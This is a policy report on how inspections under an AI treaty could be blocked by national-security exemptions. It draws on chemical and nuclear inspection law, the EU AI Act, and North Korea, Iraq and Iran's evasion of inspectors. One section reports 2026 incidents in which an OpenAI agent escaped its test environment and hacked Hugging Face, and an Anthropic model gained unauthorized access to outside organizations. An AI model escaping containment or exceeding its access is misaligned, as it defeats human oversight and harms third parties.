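If another party requested a challenge inspection of an American factory and the President denied it under section 6727, the refusal would probably stand under American law. When a federal statute conflicts with an earlier treaty, US courts apply the statute. They try to interpret statutes in ways that avoid a conflict, and a judge might read the exception as permission only to limit access. But that reading would be hard to reconcile with the statute's text, which allows the President to "deny a request to inspect."

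The President's refusal would breach the treaty. Each party "shall permit" the inspection, and a state can't use its own law to justify breaking an international obligation. The nuclear exclusion doesn't create the same conflict, because the United States wrote it into its agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which accepted it. Congress added the chemical weapons exception without the other parties' agreement, after the treaty was in force.

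The convention prohibits reservations to its articles, including the one that requires parties to permit challenge inspections. The United States therefore could not have obtained the same exception through a reservation, a formal statement a state makes when joining a treaty to decline part of it. Congress achieved much the same result in domestic law by passing an ordinary statute.

Even without the statute, a President could order officials to turn inspectors away. The statute makes this easier because neither the President nor the officials have to break American law to do it. A factory owner charged with blocking an inspection would also have a good defense, because the statute punishes people only for obstructing inspections that it authorizes.

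Other parties to the treaty could respond to a refusal, but probably not very forcefully. Syria lost some of its treaty rights after it used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). A single American refusal, with no proven chemical attack, would be a much weaker case for punishment, and the United States has far more influence than Syria.

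### No challenge inspection so far

OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no party requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the treaty took effect, and mid-2025. No President could therefore have refused one in that period. The update does not show whether a President has ever refused a routine inspection.

States have had serious suspicions during that time but have preferred other methods. The OPCW has sent missions to Syria, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and several other countries under arrangements made for each case. After a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the United States and its allies launched airstrikes. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead.

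The pattern continued in March 2026, when France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom used a milder procedure in the same article of the treaty to ask Russia for clarification. Russia replied eight days later, within the ten-day limit. France wrote to the Executive Council about the matter again in May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

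Sudan looks like an even more natural case for a challenge inspection. Journalists and human rights groups have reported that its military used chlorine as a weapon in 2024, which Sudan denies. In allAfrica's *Disturbing Reports of Sudan's Military Using Chlorine Gas*, Human Rights Watch calls for an investigation that would include a challenge inspection. Former OPCW officials interviewed eight witnesses and found credible evidence of exposure to toxic chemicals, but could not identify the substance or prove an attack. Experts consulted by The Washington Post said a firm conclusion about a weapons program would require access to the sites.

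Several countries responded by asking Sudan for clarification. In September, the OPCW told The National (2026) that this process was continuing and that the organisation was ready to do more if a member formally asked. The Executive Council was still examining the allegations at the end of November, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026). There was no sign that any state had requested an inspection.

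The American exception can't be the main reason for this reluctance, since states have not requested inspections of countries without such a law either. A request is a public accusation, and the accused state may respond with a request of its own. Inspections also face practical obstacles. By May 2025, 51 of the treaty's 193 parties had not told the OPCW where inspectors should enter their country, and 107 had not told it which radio frequencies inspectors could use.

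Nobody knows how much harm the exception would do, because the treaty has gone 29 years without a challenge inspection. A President might never invoke it, or might use the threat of refusal to negotiate tighter limits on what inspectors see. Other governments might treat a refusal as close to an admission of guilt, in which case using the power would hurt the United States. They might also react very little, and other states could then refuse inspections too.

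### What this means for an AI agreement

An AI agreement would face the same risk because governments would need domestic laws to send inspectors into private data centers. Suppose the agreement let a state exempt no more than 10,000 chips at a campus of 100,000. If the state's legislature then passed a provision like section 6727, its leader could close the whole campus to inspectors. That would exempt ten times as many chips as the agreement allowed, without any change to the agreement's text.

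Governments might also be tempted to refuse inspections more often for AI than for chemical weapons. Many countries openly want the most capable AI, while few would admit to wanting chemical weapons. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues expect states to accept transparency roughly in proportion to the danger they perceive. A legislature that doubted the danger of advanced AI, or feared losing a technological lead more, would have good reason to keep the power to refuse.

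To reduce the risk, each party could publish its implementing legislation before the agreement takes effect, and the others could delay their own obligations if that legislation allowed refusals that the treaty did not. Some legislatures would resent foreign governments judging their laws, and the process would slow ratification. But the other parties would have the most leverage at that stage, before they had opened their own data centers to inspectors. The parties would also need to repeat the review whenever one of them amended its law, since Congress could add an exception years after the United States joined.

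## How do nuclear agreements and AI laws define what is exempt?

Before opening its own data centers to inspection, a government would need to check the exact wording of the other parties' exemptions. On a campus with one classified room and ten commercial halls, a single word can determine whether the exemption covers only the room or extends to the halls. US nuclear agreements exempt anything "associated" with sensitive activities and let American officials decide what that includes. The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems only as far as their purposes are "exclusively" military or security-related.

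### The nuclear voluntary offer

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* lists five nuclear-weapon states that have no such duty: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All five had exploded a nuclear device before 1967.

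Japan and several European countries objected to this inequality during the treaty negotiations, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Application of Safeguards in the United States*. Inspections cost money and might expose trade secrets, which could disadvantage their nuclear industries. In 1967 President Johnson promised to open American nuclear facilities to the same inspections, except where national security was at stake. The State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) calls this offer critical to winning over countries such as Germany and Japan.

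The resulting agreement, called the voluntary offer, took effect in 1980. Under it, the United States gives the IAEA a list of facilities "not associated with activities with direct national security significance" and may add or remove facilities as it sees fit.

An American facility is therefore closed to inspectors unless the government lists it. If an AI agreement used the same design, a state could keep a training cluster closed by leaving it off the list. The state would never have to claim an exemption, so inspectors would have no refusal to challenge.

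The United Kingdom made a similar offer, which an agreement describes as "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only" (UK government, 2018). American officials decide what counts as "direct" national security significance, so they can interpret their exclusion as broadly as they want, even though its wording looks narrower than the British wording.

### The exclusion in the Additional Protocol

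After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned how far Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program had advanced. IAEA members then negotiated a model for stronger agreements, called Additional Protocols, which require states to declare more and give inspectors access to more places. Many countries without nuclear weapons urged the United States to accept the new rules. In May 1997, according to the US nuclear regulator (NRC, 1997), an American representative read the IAEA's board a message from President Clinton. Clinton promised that the United States would apply every provision except where information or locations of direct national security significance were involved.

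The United States signed its own Additional Protocol in 1998, and it took effect in 2009. Article 1.b lets the United States exclude anything that it decides would give the IAEA access to:

- activities with direct national security significance
- locations associated with those activities
- information associated with those activities

The word "associated" extends the exclusion furthest, because an activity must itself have direct significance, but a location needs only a connection to such an activity. In an AI agreement, a commercial training hall with no secrets could qualify because it shared a network or a power supply with a classified room. The State Department wrote in its analysis that the United States will keep certain activities outside the protocol even at locations in its civil nuclear program, and that the IAEA "knows and accepts" this.

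The government department or agency whose secrets are at stake decides whether to invoke the exclusion, subject to the President's authority. The United States has "sole discretion" over whether an activity qualifies, so the IAEA can't overrule the decision.

The IAEA may not learn that officials have excluded a place. The United States declares only activities that are unclassified and that it can give inspectors enough access to verify. Excluded places never appear in the declaration, and most of the inspectors' access rights apply only to declared places. The IAEA can ask to take environmental samples elsewhere, but the United States has said it will refuse if the location qualifies for the exclusion.

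In 2006, Congress made the exclusion compulsory for some sites. The US Code's *Protection of National Security Information and Activities* bars the government from declaring any current or former Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance, or letting the IAEA inspect it.

The statute also bars the government from giving the IAEA information of direct national security significance about any facility "associated with activities" of either department. A similar clause in an AI law could cover a developer's private data center if the developer did defense work there. The bar would apply only to information of that significance, but American officials would again decide what qualified.

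### Managed access as a choice

Article 7 of the protocol allows managed access for safety reasons and to protect commercial secrets or information that could help others build nuclear weapons. Article 1.c also allows it for national security, a ground that countries without nuclear weapons can't use.

The State Department gives an example similar to the campus with one classified room, in which civil nuclear work takes place at an installation also used for national security work. If officials find that shrouds, closed doors and similar measures can protect the secrets, they can let inspectors see the civil part.

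The protocol does not require officials to try managed access before they exclude inspectors. The Pentagon's own instruction does, but the Pentagon can change that internal rule without asking the IAEA.

Officials can also exclude a single inspection method. The State Department planned to stop the IAEA from taking environmental samples at current and former nuclear weapons sites, because traces of material could reveal what happened there. At a data center, the equivalent might be to let inspectors count chips but not read their activity logs. That would be much better than barring inspectors entirely, although they couldn't tell from a count alone what the chips were doing.

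For some locations, the protocol requires the United States to make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA in other ways if it can't provide access. The exclusion in Article 1.b removes this duty too, so inspectors who lose access under it have no right to a power reading, a summary of records or any other substitute.

### Why the United States got these terms

Inspections in countries without nuclear weapons are meant to detect secret weapons programs. If those countries could exclude military work, inspectors would miss these programs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes the United States as a nuclear-weapon state, so inspectors there have no forbidden weapons program to detect.

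The American protocol contains no disarmament commitments. The United States told the IAEA that it expected visits meant to make inspections in other countries more effective. Congress later described American participation as "completely voluntary" in findings now in the US Code. Other countries gave up little by accepting a broad exclusion and gained some assurance that American companies would face similar burdens.

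This bargain would make little sense under an AI agreement that limited every party's training. The countries with the leading frontier developers would be best placed to demand an American-style exclusion, since an agreement without them would achieve little. They would also be the countries the others most needed to inspect. If they got the exclusion, inspectors would mainly be able to check the countries with the least frontier training.

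A leading AI power might still refuse to join on any other terms. The other parties would then have to decide whether partial access was worth having. It plainly was in the nuclear case, because the main purpose of inspecting the United States was to persuade others to accept inspections. In the AI case, it would depend on how much computing power the exclusion covered.

### What the EU means by "exclusively"

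The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is a product law that sets duties for companies that sell or use AI in the EU. The European Commission can fine developers that fail to comply. The Act does not provide for international inspections, but its military exemption is a useful model because its drafters wrote it for AI and had to deal with products that serve both soldiers and civilians.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems to the extent that they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes." The exemption can cover private contractors as well as armies. But it depends on what a system is for, so a defense contract does not by itself exempt the company's other systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended other parts of Article 2 in July 2026 and left this exemption unchanged.

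*Recital 24*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, deals with mixed purposes. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but are not binding rules themselves. This one distinguishes several situations:

| Situation | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells a system only for military use | No |
| Someone uses a military system for civilian work, even temporarily | Yes, and whoever uses it that way must make sure it complies |
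| A company sells one system for both military and civilian use | Yes, though the military's own use stays exempt |
| Armed forces adopt a civilian system, with or without changes | Not to the military use |

### One model, two customers

Suppose an American developer trains a general-purpose model, sells it to the European public through a chatbot and gives the Pentagon a copy for a classified network. The Pentagon then has a second copy trained further on secret data.

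The AI Act applies to the public version. According to the law firm Freshfields, a developer places a general-purpose model on the EU market when it first makes the model available there commercially. Offering it through a chatbot or a cloud service is enough. The Pentagon contract does not release the developer from its duties for that model.

The Act does not cover the Pentagon's use of its own copy and would not cover its use of the specially trained version. Even without the exemption, EU law would have little reach over an American military network. If the developer later sold the specially trained version to European companies, the exemption would not cover those sales.

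The exemption in Article 2(3) mentions AI *systems*, such as a chatbot, but not general-purpose *models*, which have separate rules under the Act, as the European Commission explains. A developer might argue that a model it built solely for an army should also be exempt. A regulator could reply that the drafters named models in the Act's research exemption but not in this one. Either way, a model that the developer also sells to the public would not be exempt.

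Mistral, a French frontier developer, may become a real test case for the exemption. It has been building defense models with the German firm Helsing since early 2025, according to The Next Web's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026). Models that serve only military purposes have a strong claim to the exemption, but Mistral's public models don't, even if the same engineers trained them on the same chips.

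If inspection rules used this wording, inspectors could enter the ten commercial halls, and only the classified room would be exempt. A hall used for military work on weekdays and commercial training on weekends would not be exempt. To keep an exemption, the developer would have to separate the two kinds of work, which would also make the site easier to inspect.

The wording has a serious weakness for an agreement that limits training. Regulators can apply a product law once they know who is buying the product, but inspectors need to know the purpose of a training run while it is happening. A developer could declare a run exclusively military, finish it without inspection and then sell the model to the public. The AI Act would apply once the model went on sale, but by then it would be too late to stop the run. An AI agreement would therefore need to require the developer to preserve the run's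 records in case the model's purpose changed.

### What EU courts require

EU member states added the broad exemption late in the negotiations over the AI Act. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024) argues that it contradicts earlier rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In a 2020 case brought by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, the court limited the national security exception to purely governmental activity. EU law can still apply when a state requires private companies to take part, for example by keeping customer data.

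Article 2(3) of the AI Act does not make this distinction, because it covers any type of entity. If the court applied its earlier reasoning to the Act, a private developer's involvement would weaken a claim of national security. Claims based on defense contracts rest on the opposite assumption. The court has not yet ruled on the exemption, and it might accept that lawmakers can choose to leave military AI out of a particular law.

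The court has also held that a state can't escape EU law merely by saying that a measure is for national security. In a separate 2020 case against Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic over their refusal to take in asylum seekers, it interpreted security exceptions strictly and required a state relying on one to prove that it was needed.

The court also distinguishes threats to national security from threats to public security, a broader category. As Vogiatzoglou explains, a threat to national security must be serious and either present or foreseeable, while public security includes general and permanent risks. By that standard, evidence that a foreign service was trying to steal a model's weights would support an exemption much better than a general worry that inspectors might learn something useful. The two categories are hard to separate in practice, and terrorism and cyberattacks can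 fall into both.

Civil society groups fear that governments will stretch the exemption to cover matters such as border control. Vogiatzoglou notes that EU countries have no common definition of national security, which makes this easier. But she doubts that many companies will use the exemption to avoid the Act, because they would have to develop systems solely for security agencies, which might not be profitable. As with classified work in the United States, that deterrent disappears if the state covers the cost.

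### The exemption for research

A frontier developer might not need a military exemption in Europe while it is still training a model. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of AI systems or models before they are released or put into service, whether or not the work involves secrets or a defense customer. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, reads this as covering both the training that creates a base model and later training that improves it. An AI agreement would most need to check these activities.

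Two incidents in the summer of 2026 raised the question of where this exemption ends. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both developers.

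The Commission's AI Office sent its first requests for information to leading developers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, didn't name the companies but said the requests covered, among other subjects, whether models run in environments they can't escape (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not cover development and testing, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape from a test as putting a model into service. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that it became enforceable once an escaped model affected the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarizes both positions.

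Scannell's reading fits the text better if the model existed only for testing, but the Commission has a stronger case if the developer was already using it in its own business. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models that developers never release to the public. It points out that, according to OpenAI, an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways to read the Act as covering internal use, but treats the research exemption as a possible obstacle.

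The Commission may soon have to choose a legal theory. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or be delayed until January. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

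Even if the Commission's view prevailed, it would do little to help inspectors. The Commission official's argument applies after a model has escaped and caused harm, but inspectors under an AI agreement would need access to training before anything went wrong. An agreement that copied Article 2(8) would therefore leave most frontier training uninspected, however narrowly it defined military work.

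### The Council of Europe and US states

In 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member countries, opened for signature a treaty on AI that excludes national defense. Parties also don't have to apply it to activities "related to" protecting their national security interests, a much looser link than "exclusively." Those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Vogiatzoglou finds the exception hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights has no similar exclusion for national security.

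The same treaty's research exemption is narrower than the AI Act's. It covers work on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An AI agreement could adapt this by exempting small experiments but not training runs above a set size.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A federal contract exempts a developer only where the law "strictly conflicts" with the contract's terms, but the developer and the agency could create such a conflict by writing broad secrecy terms into the contract.

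SB 53 also lets developers remove information from published documents to protect national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years. An AI agreement could apply the same rule to training records, so that inspectors could examine them if an exemption ended.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also regulate frontier developers. Even if neither exempts defense work, they could not force a developer to disclose classified information, because federal law overrides conflicting state law.

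In the table, "substitute" means what a state or company must provide in place of the information or access it withholds.

| Text | What is exempt | Required link to defense | Who decides | Required substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary offer to the IAEA | Sites left off the US list | Association with an activity of "direct national security significance" | The US government | None |
| US Additional Protocol | Activities, sites, information and individual inspection methods | Direct significance, or association with such an activity | The affected US agency | None; managed access is optional |
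| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | AI systems, as far as their purpose qualifies | "Exclusively" military, defense or national security purposes | The Commission and national authorities, then the EU's courts | None, but civilian uses stay covered |
| EU AI Act, Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development before release | None | The Commission and national authorities, then the EU's courts | None |
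| Council of Europe AI treaty | National defense, and activities that protect national security | Any relation to national security interests | Each party, at least initially | None, but international law still applies |
| California's SB 53, contract clause | Duties that conflict with a federal contract | A "strict" conflict with the contract's terms | The developer initially, then the courts | None |
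| California's SB 53, redaction rule | Information in published documents | A need to protect national security | The developer initially, then the courts | A description and reason where possible; the full version kept for five years |

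## Have states used military status to keep inspectors out?

Careful wording does little to help inspectors if a state can call a site military and refuse to open it. North Korea, Iraq and Iran resisted inspections at guarded or military sites during disputes over nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. None had a recognized right to close a suspected site on security grounds, but each kept inspectors out long enough to affect what they could learn.

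### North Korea's two waste sites

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted IAEA inspectors in 1992. It told them that it had extracted a small amount of plutonium, which can fuel a nuclear weapon, in a single operation in 1990. According to a briefing by the IAEA (1993), the inspectors' samples contradicted this account. The declared plutonium did not match the waste, which suggested that North Korea had produced other plutonium it had not declared and other waste that inspectors had not seen.

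Inspectors looked for the missing waste because it is much harder to hide than plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but producing each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste.

In September 1992 North Korea let IAEA officials visit two places at its Yongbyon nuclear complex. One was plainly not nuclear. The other was a building that contained military equipment and, according to North Korea, had only one story. Satellite pictures taken during its construction later revealed a lower floor, by then hidden by landscaping, that looked designed for nuclear waste. Other pictures showed North Korea covering a second apparent waste site with earth, removing the road to it and planting trees.

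The IAEA asked to take samples at both the building and the buried site. North Korea replied that both places were military and unrelated to nuclear work. In February 1993 the agency formally requested a *special inspection*, which goes beyond routine visits. It had never before requested one at an undeclared site.

Blix accepted that North Korea might have military secrets to protect. The *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records his offer to discuss ways of protecting them, provided that inspectors could still do their job and take samples. But he held that a state could not exempt a site from inspection by putting military equipment in it when there was already evidence of nuclear waste.

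North Korea refused the inspection and on March 12 announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's board referred the case to the UN Security Council in April. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, but in 1994 the IAEA reported that it still had no access to the sites. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Some of North Korea's fear was probably sincere. The Korean War had ended without a peace treaty, and the government argued that if it opened one military site, the United States would demand another the next day. But ordinary military secrecy doesn't explain why it disguised the places where the missing waste might be. The claim of military status was therefore probably strategic, although nobody could prove what the sites held without samples.

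### Iraq's sensitive and presidential sites

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, longer-range missiles and nuclear weapons program. It gave the IAEA and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, the right to immediate, unrestricted access.

The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team that investigated Iraq's weapons programs after the 2003 invasion, found that the Special Republican Guard had at first hidden missiles, documents and uranium enrichment equipment. In 1991 the UN inspection commission, UNSCOM, often named a site 24 hours before visiting, so Iraqi officials could move material out and bring it back afterward. That July, Saddam Hussein also ordered large numbers of undeclared weapons destroyed in secret, and Iraq failed to document the destruction.

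In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraq then had to admit to much more than it had declared, and UNSCOM began to investigate how Iraq had hidden it. This led inspectors to the Special Republican Guard, which the Washington Institute, a US think tank, describes as responsible for both concealing weapons and protecting the regime. Inspectors could hardly investigate the concealment without also learning how Saddam was protected.

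After standoffs in March and June 1996, UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, agreed to special procedures for sites that Iraq called sensitive. Inspectors would accept some delay, and Iraq would let them into any site. According to a declassified US note titled *Why did UNSCOM Executive Director Ekeus agree to the sensitive site modalities*, Ekeus saw no other way to make Iraq comply. Iraq then used the procedures to delay and limit inspections of ministries and security facilities.

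Iraq declared eight "presidential" sites off limits. In February 1998, when a US-led attack may have been only days away, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated a compromise, as Diamond and Leklem recount in *Iraq Strikes New Deal On Inspections at Special Sites*. Under the UN memorandum, Iraq promised unrestricted access, but UNSCOM had to respect Iraq's "legitimate concerns" about national security, sovereignty and dignity, and senior diplomats would accompany the inspectors.

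The inspectors made brief visits to about 1,000 buildings in eight days. Annan (1998) forwarded their report to the Security Council in *Letter dated 15 April 1998 from the Secretary-General*. They found nothing prohibited, but they were not conducting a search, and Iraq had more than a month to prepare beforehand. Most of the buildings were empty, and the sites outside Baghdad contained no documents or computers. Iraq said it had cleared them because it expected an attack. That was believable, but Iraq would also have had reason to clear them if it was hiding records.

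Iraq also saw the visits as a limited series, while UNSCOM wanted continuing access. Iraq stopped cooperating later that year, and the United States and Britain bombed the country in December.

After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no stockpiles to justify the suspicion. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study based partly on captured Iraqi records, notes that UNSCOM's later requests had extended to Saddam's personal security. He had good reason to worry, since the United States wanted him out of power. In 1999 US officials acknowledged that the United States had used UNSCOM to gather intelligence on Iraq. But the study gives more weight to another motive, Saddam's belief that sanctions would continue no matter what he revealed.

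Iraq's security claims were partly strategic and partly sincere, and the balance changed over time. In the early 1990s, the guards were hiding weapons material. By 1998 they had far fewer weapons secrets to protect, though the Iraq Survey Group found that officials were still hiding documents and clearing sites before inspections. Other governments took this behavior as evidence of weapons that Iraq no longer had.

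### The building at Parchin

Parchin is a large military complex near Tehran. Iran let inspectors visit twice in 2005, but they did not go to the building later in dispute. Other governments told the IAEA that in 2000 Iran had installed a large cylinder there, in which it could set off up to 70 kilograms of high explosives. Engineers can use such a cylinder to test how an explosion would compress the core of a nuclear weapon, with a harmless metal in place of the nuclear material.

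The IAEA asked to see the location in February 2012. Its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) reports that satellite images from the next few years showed Iran covering the main building, replacing parts of its walls and roof, demolishing five nearby structures and scraping the ground over a wide area.

In July 2015, Iran agreed to a nuclear deal that included a 24-day procedure for future access disputes, and to a separate arrangement for Parchin. That September, the IAEA's chief, Yukiya Amano, confirmed that Iranians had helped take samples there by swiping surfaces for dust, according to RFE/RL's *IAEA Says Iran Took Samples At Military Site* (2015). Iran's nuclear agency claimed no IAEA officials had been present, while Amano said the IAEA had monitored the process and could vouch for the samples. A news report, *IAEA completes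 investigation into Iran's nuclear past*, asked how both statements could be true.

When Amano visited the building, he saw signs of recent renovation but no cylinder. Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives. But the samples contained no trace of the compounds that long storage would have left.

The samples from Parchin contained two particles of processed natural uranium, which the IAEA considered too few to show that Iran had used nuclear material there. FDD's *Uranium Particles at Parchin Indicate Possible Undeclared Iranian Nuclear Activities* (2016), a memo from an advocacy group, relays US officials' view that the particles probably came from weapons work. The IAEA's final assessment still linked a cylinder at the site to explosive tests, and new satellite images supported earlier signs that a large cylindrical object had stood there in 2000.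 Truthout's *IAEA's Final Report on Iran Nuclear Program Defends Discredited Parchin Cylinder Claims* therefore goes too far in arguing that the agency had in effect withdrawn its allegation about such tests. In 2018 Israel announced that it had seized an Iranian nuclear archive. Photographs from the archive appear to show the cylinder, but Iran calls the archive a fabrication.

The IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to nuclear weapons until the end of 2003. Iran surely had secrets in other parts of Parchin, a working military complex, but protecting them doesn't explain why it rebuilt the building that inspectors had asked to see. Its resistance to inspection of that building was probably mostly strategic, even if its concern about the rest of the complex was sincere.

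### How delay affected the evidence

| Sites | Wait for access | What the state did before inspectors could look | Evidence that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's two waste sites | Inspectors never gained the access they requested | Hid a lower floor and buried a waste site | Samples from the declared plutonium plant |
| Iraq's presidential sites | About a month after the 1998 agreement | Removed most contents | The buildings and their layout |
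| Main building at Parchin | More than three and a half years | Renovated it and cleared the surroundings | Dust, and older satellite images |

Delays hurt inspections most when the evidence was easy to carry away. During a month's delay, Iraq removed nearly every document and computer. Nuclear and chemical traces lasted longer. The IAEA said that Iran's alterations at Parchin had "seriously undermined" its work, but dust from the site still cast doubt on Iran's explanation.

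A data center would be more like the Iraqi palaces. Chips carry no chemical residue of the models they have trained, so the evidence of a finished run is mostly in records, which the operator could delete in far less than a month. Even perfect records might reach inspectors too late. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that detecting a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model gives inspectors information but no warning.

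Iraq also shows how missing records can hurt a state that has complied. It destroyed weapons as the Security Council required, but in secret, and then could not prove it. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that this prolonged the sanctions. If a developer erased the logs of an exempt cluster to protect military secrets, its government could likewise be unable to prove compliance. Keeping the logs under seal would help inspectors detect violations and help a compliant government show that it had committed none.

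### Whether outside intelligence helped

Foreign satellite pictures narrowed the dispute with North Korea from an entire nuclear complex to two sites. The pictures were persuasive because the IAEA's own samples had already shown that something was missing. Intelligence from other governments also led the agency to one building at Parchin.

In Iraq, foreign intelligence eventually made the dispute worse. Analysts knew that Iraq had lied before, and they wrongly took its continued concealment as a sign that it still had weapons.

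*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that the IAEA relies on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret nuclear facilities. But an accused state can easily dismiss these tips. North Korea said the United States had fabricated the evidence against it, and an AI power would probably say the same about a rival's satellite images. AI inspectors would have a stronger case if their own measurements, such as a site's electricity use, did not match the work the site had declared.

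### What special procedures cost

In the 1996 procedures, Iraq promised UNSCOM access to every site, but the procedures also established that some sites should be inspected more gently. Within two years Iraq was arguing that presidential sites were even more sensitive and needed their own, gentler rules. The Washington Institute warned at the time that the phrase "legitimate concerns" in the 1998 memorandum would give Iraq an excuse for further obstruction.

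The inspectors lost some authority too. When Iraq objected to aerial photography of the presidential sites, it took the matter to Annan instead of negotiating with the team. Annan supported the inspectors, but they warned in their report that letting a state appeal a chief inspector's decisions in this way could undercut the inspector in later disputes. Some of the diplomats also took Iraq's side in arguments with the experts they were accompanying. The visits still gave UNSCOM agreed boundaries and a record of most of the buildings.

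The sampling arrangement at Parchin mainly damaged public confidence. The Belfer Center published criticism that the sampling set a troubling precedent and that the IAEA had not revealed the details. The samples undermined Iran's account, which suggests that the procedure was not a sham, but outsiders had to take the agency's word for that. AI inspectors would invite the same doubts if they let a developer's staff copy the training logs under a confidential agreement. They could avoid some of these doubts by publishing the procedure before anyone used it.

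### Limits of the comparison

North Korea, Iraq and Iran were all under suspicion and much weaker than the countries pressing them, and Iraq had just lost a war. The IAEA could report North Korea to the Security Council, but the Council would be unlikely to help much if inspectors were turned away from an American or Chinese data center, because the United States and China can veto its decisions.

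The disputed sites also belonged mostly to governments, while frontier developers are private companies whose customers, investors and foreign employees might notice a false security claim and object to it. But inspectors at Parchin could ask for one particular building. Daley notes that a single AI cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs, so there might be no separate building to ask for.

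These cases are also well known because they became crises, so they can't show how often security claims are false. The other site IAEA officials visited at Yongbyon in September 1992 is almost forgotten because they were able to look at it and rule it out.

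## What can US secrecy and contractor law shield?

A lawsuit can expose a false security claim even if inspectors are never allowed into the facility. Suppose a frontier developer labeled ordinary commercial training as military work to hide it. An engineer fired for objecting might sue, as might investors the developer had misled. Either suit could force the developer to hand over contracts, emails and computing records that no inspector had seen.

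In US lawsuits, the government can withhold secret evidence, and contractors can sometimes avoid liability for work the government told them to do. Judges also tend to defer to officials on national security. These protections could keep evidence of a false designation from the other parties to an AI agreement, but they don't give a company or a state the right to turn away a treaty inspector.

### The state secrets privilege

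The state secrets privilege lets the US government keep evidence out of a lawsuit if disclosure would endanger national security. Because the privilege belongs to the government, a developer can't claim or waive it, but the government can intervene in a suit between private parties to claim it.

The modern rules for the state secrets privilege come from *United States v. Reynolds*, a 1953 Supreme Court case. In 1948, an Air Force bomber carrying secret electronic equipment had crashed in Georgia, killing nine people. The widows of three civilians on board sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused to provide it but offered to let surviving crew members testify. The trial judge asked to read the report privately. When the government refused that too, he ruled for the widows.

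The Supreme Court overturned his ruling and set out how the privilege works:

1. The head of the department that controls the information considers the matter personally and makes a formal claim.
2. The judge decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets.
3. The judge examines the claim more closely if the other side badly needs the evidence.
4. If the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, the evidence stays out, however badly the other side needs it.

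If the official's explanation is convincing enough, the judge should not insist on seeing the document, even in private. The widows later settled for less than the trial court had awarded them.

The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and a victim's daughter found it in 2000. It contained no details of the secret equipment, but it showed that the Air Force had failed to install heat shields meant to prevent engine fires, which was the kind of evidence the widows had needed.

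The families tried to reopen the case, but a federal appeals court refused in 2005. It reasoned that the Air Force might have been protecting information about how the bomber worked, and not only about the equipment on board. That may be true, but no judge compared the claim with the report while the widows' case was pending, so nobody outside the government checked it for about half a century.

### When a secret ends the whole case

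If the government successfully invokes the state secrets privilege, the court excludes the secret evidence, and the case usually continues without it. The court may dismiss the case if the plaintiff can't prove the claim without the secret, if the defendant needs the secret for a valid defense, or if a trial would be too likely to reveal it.

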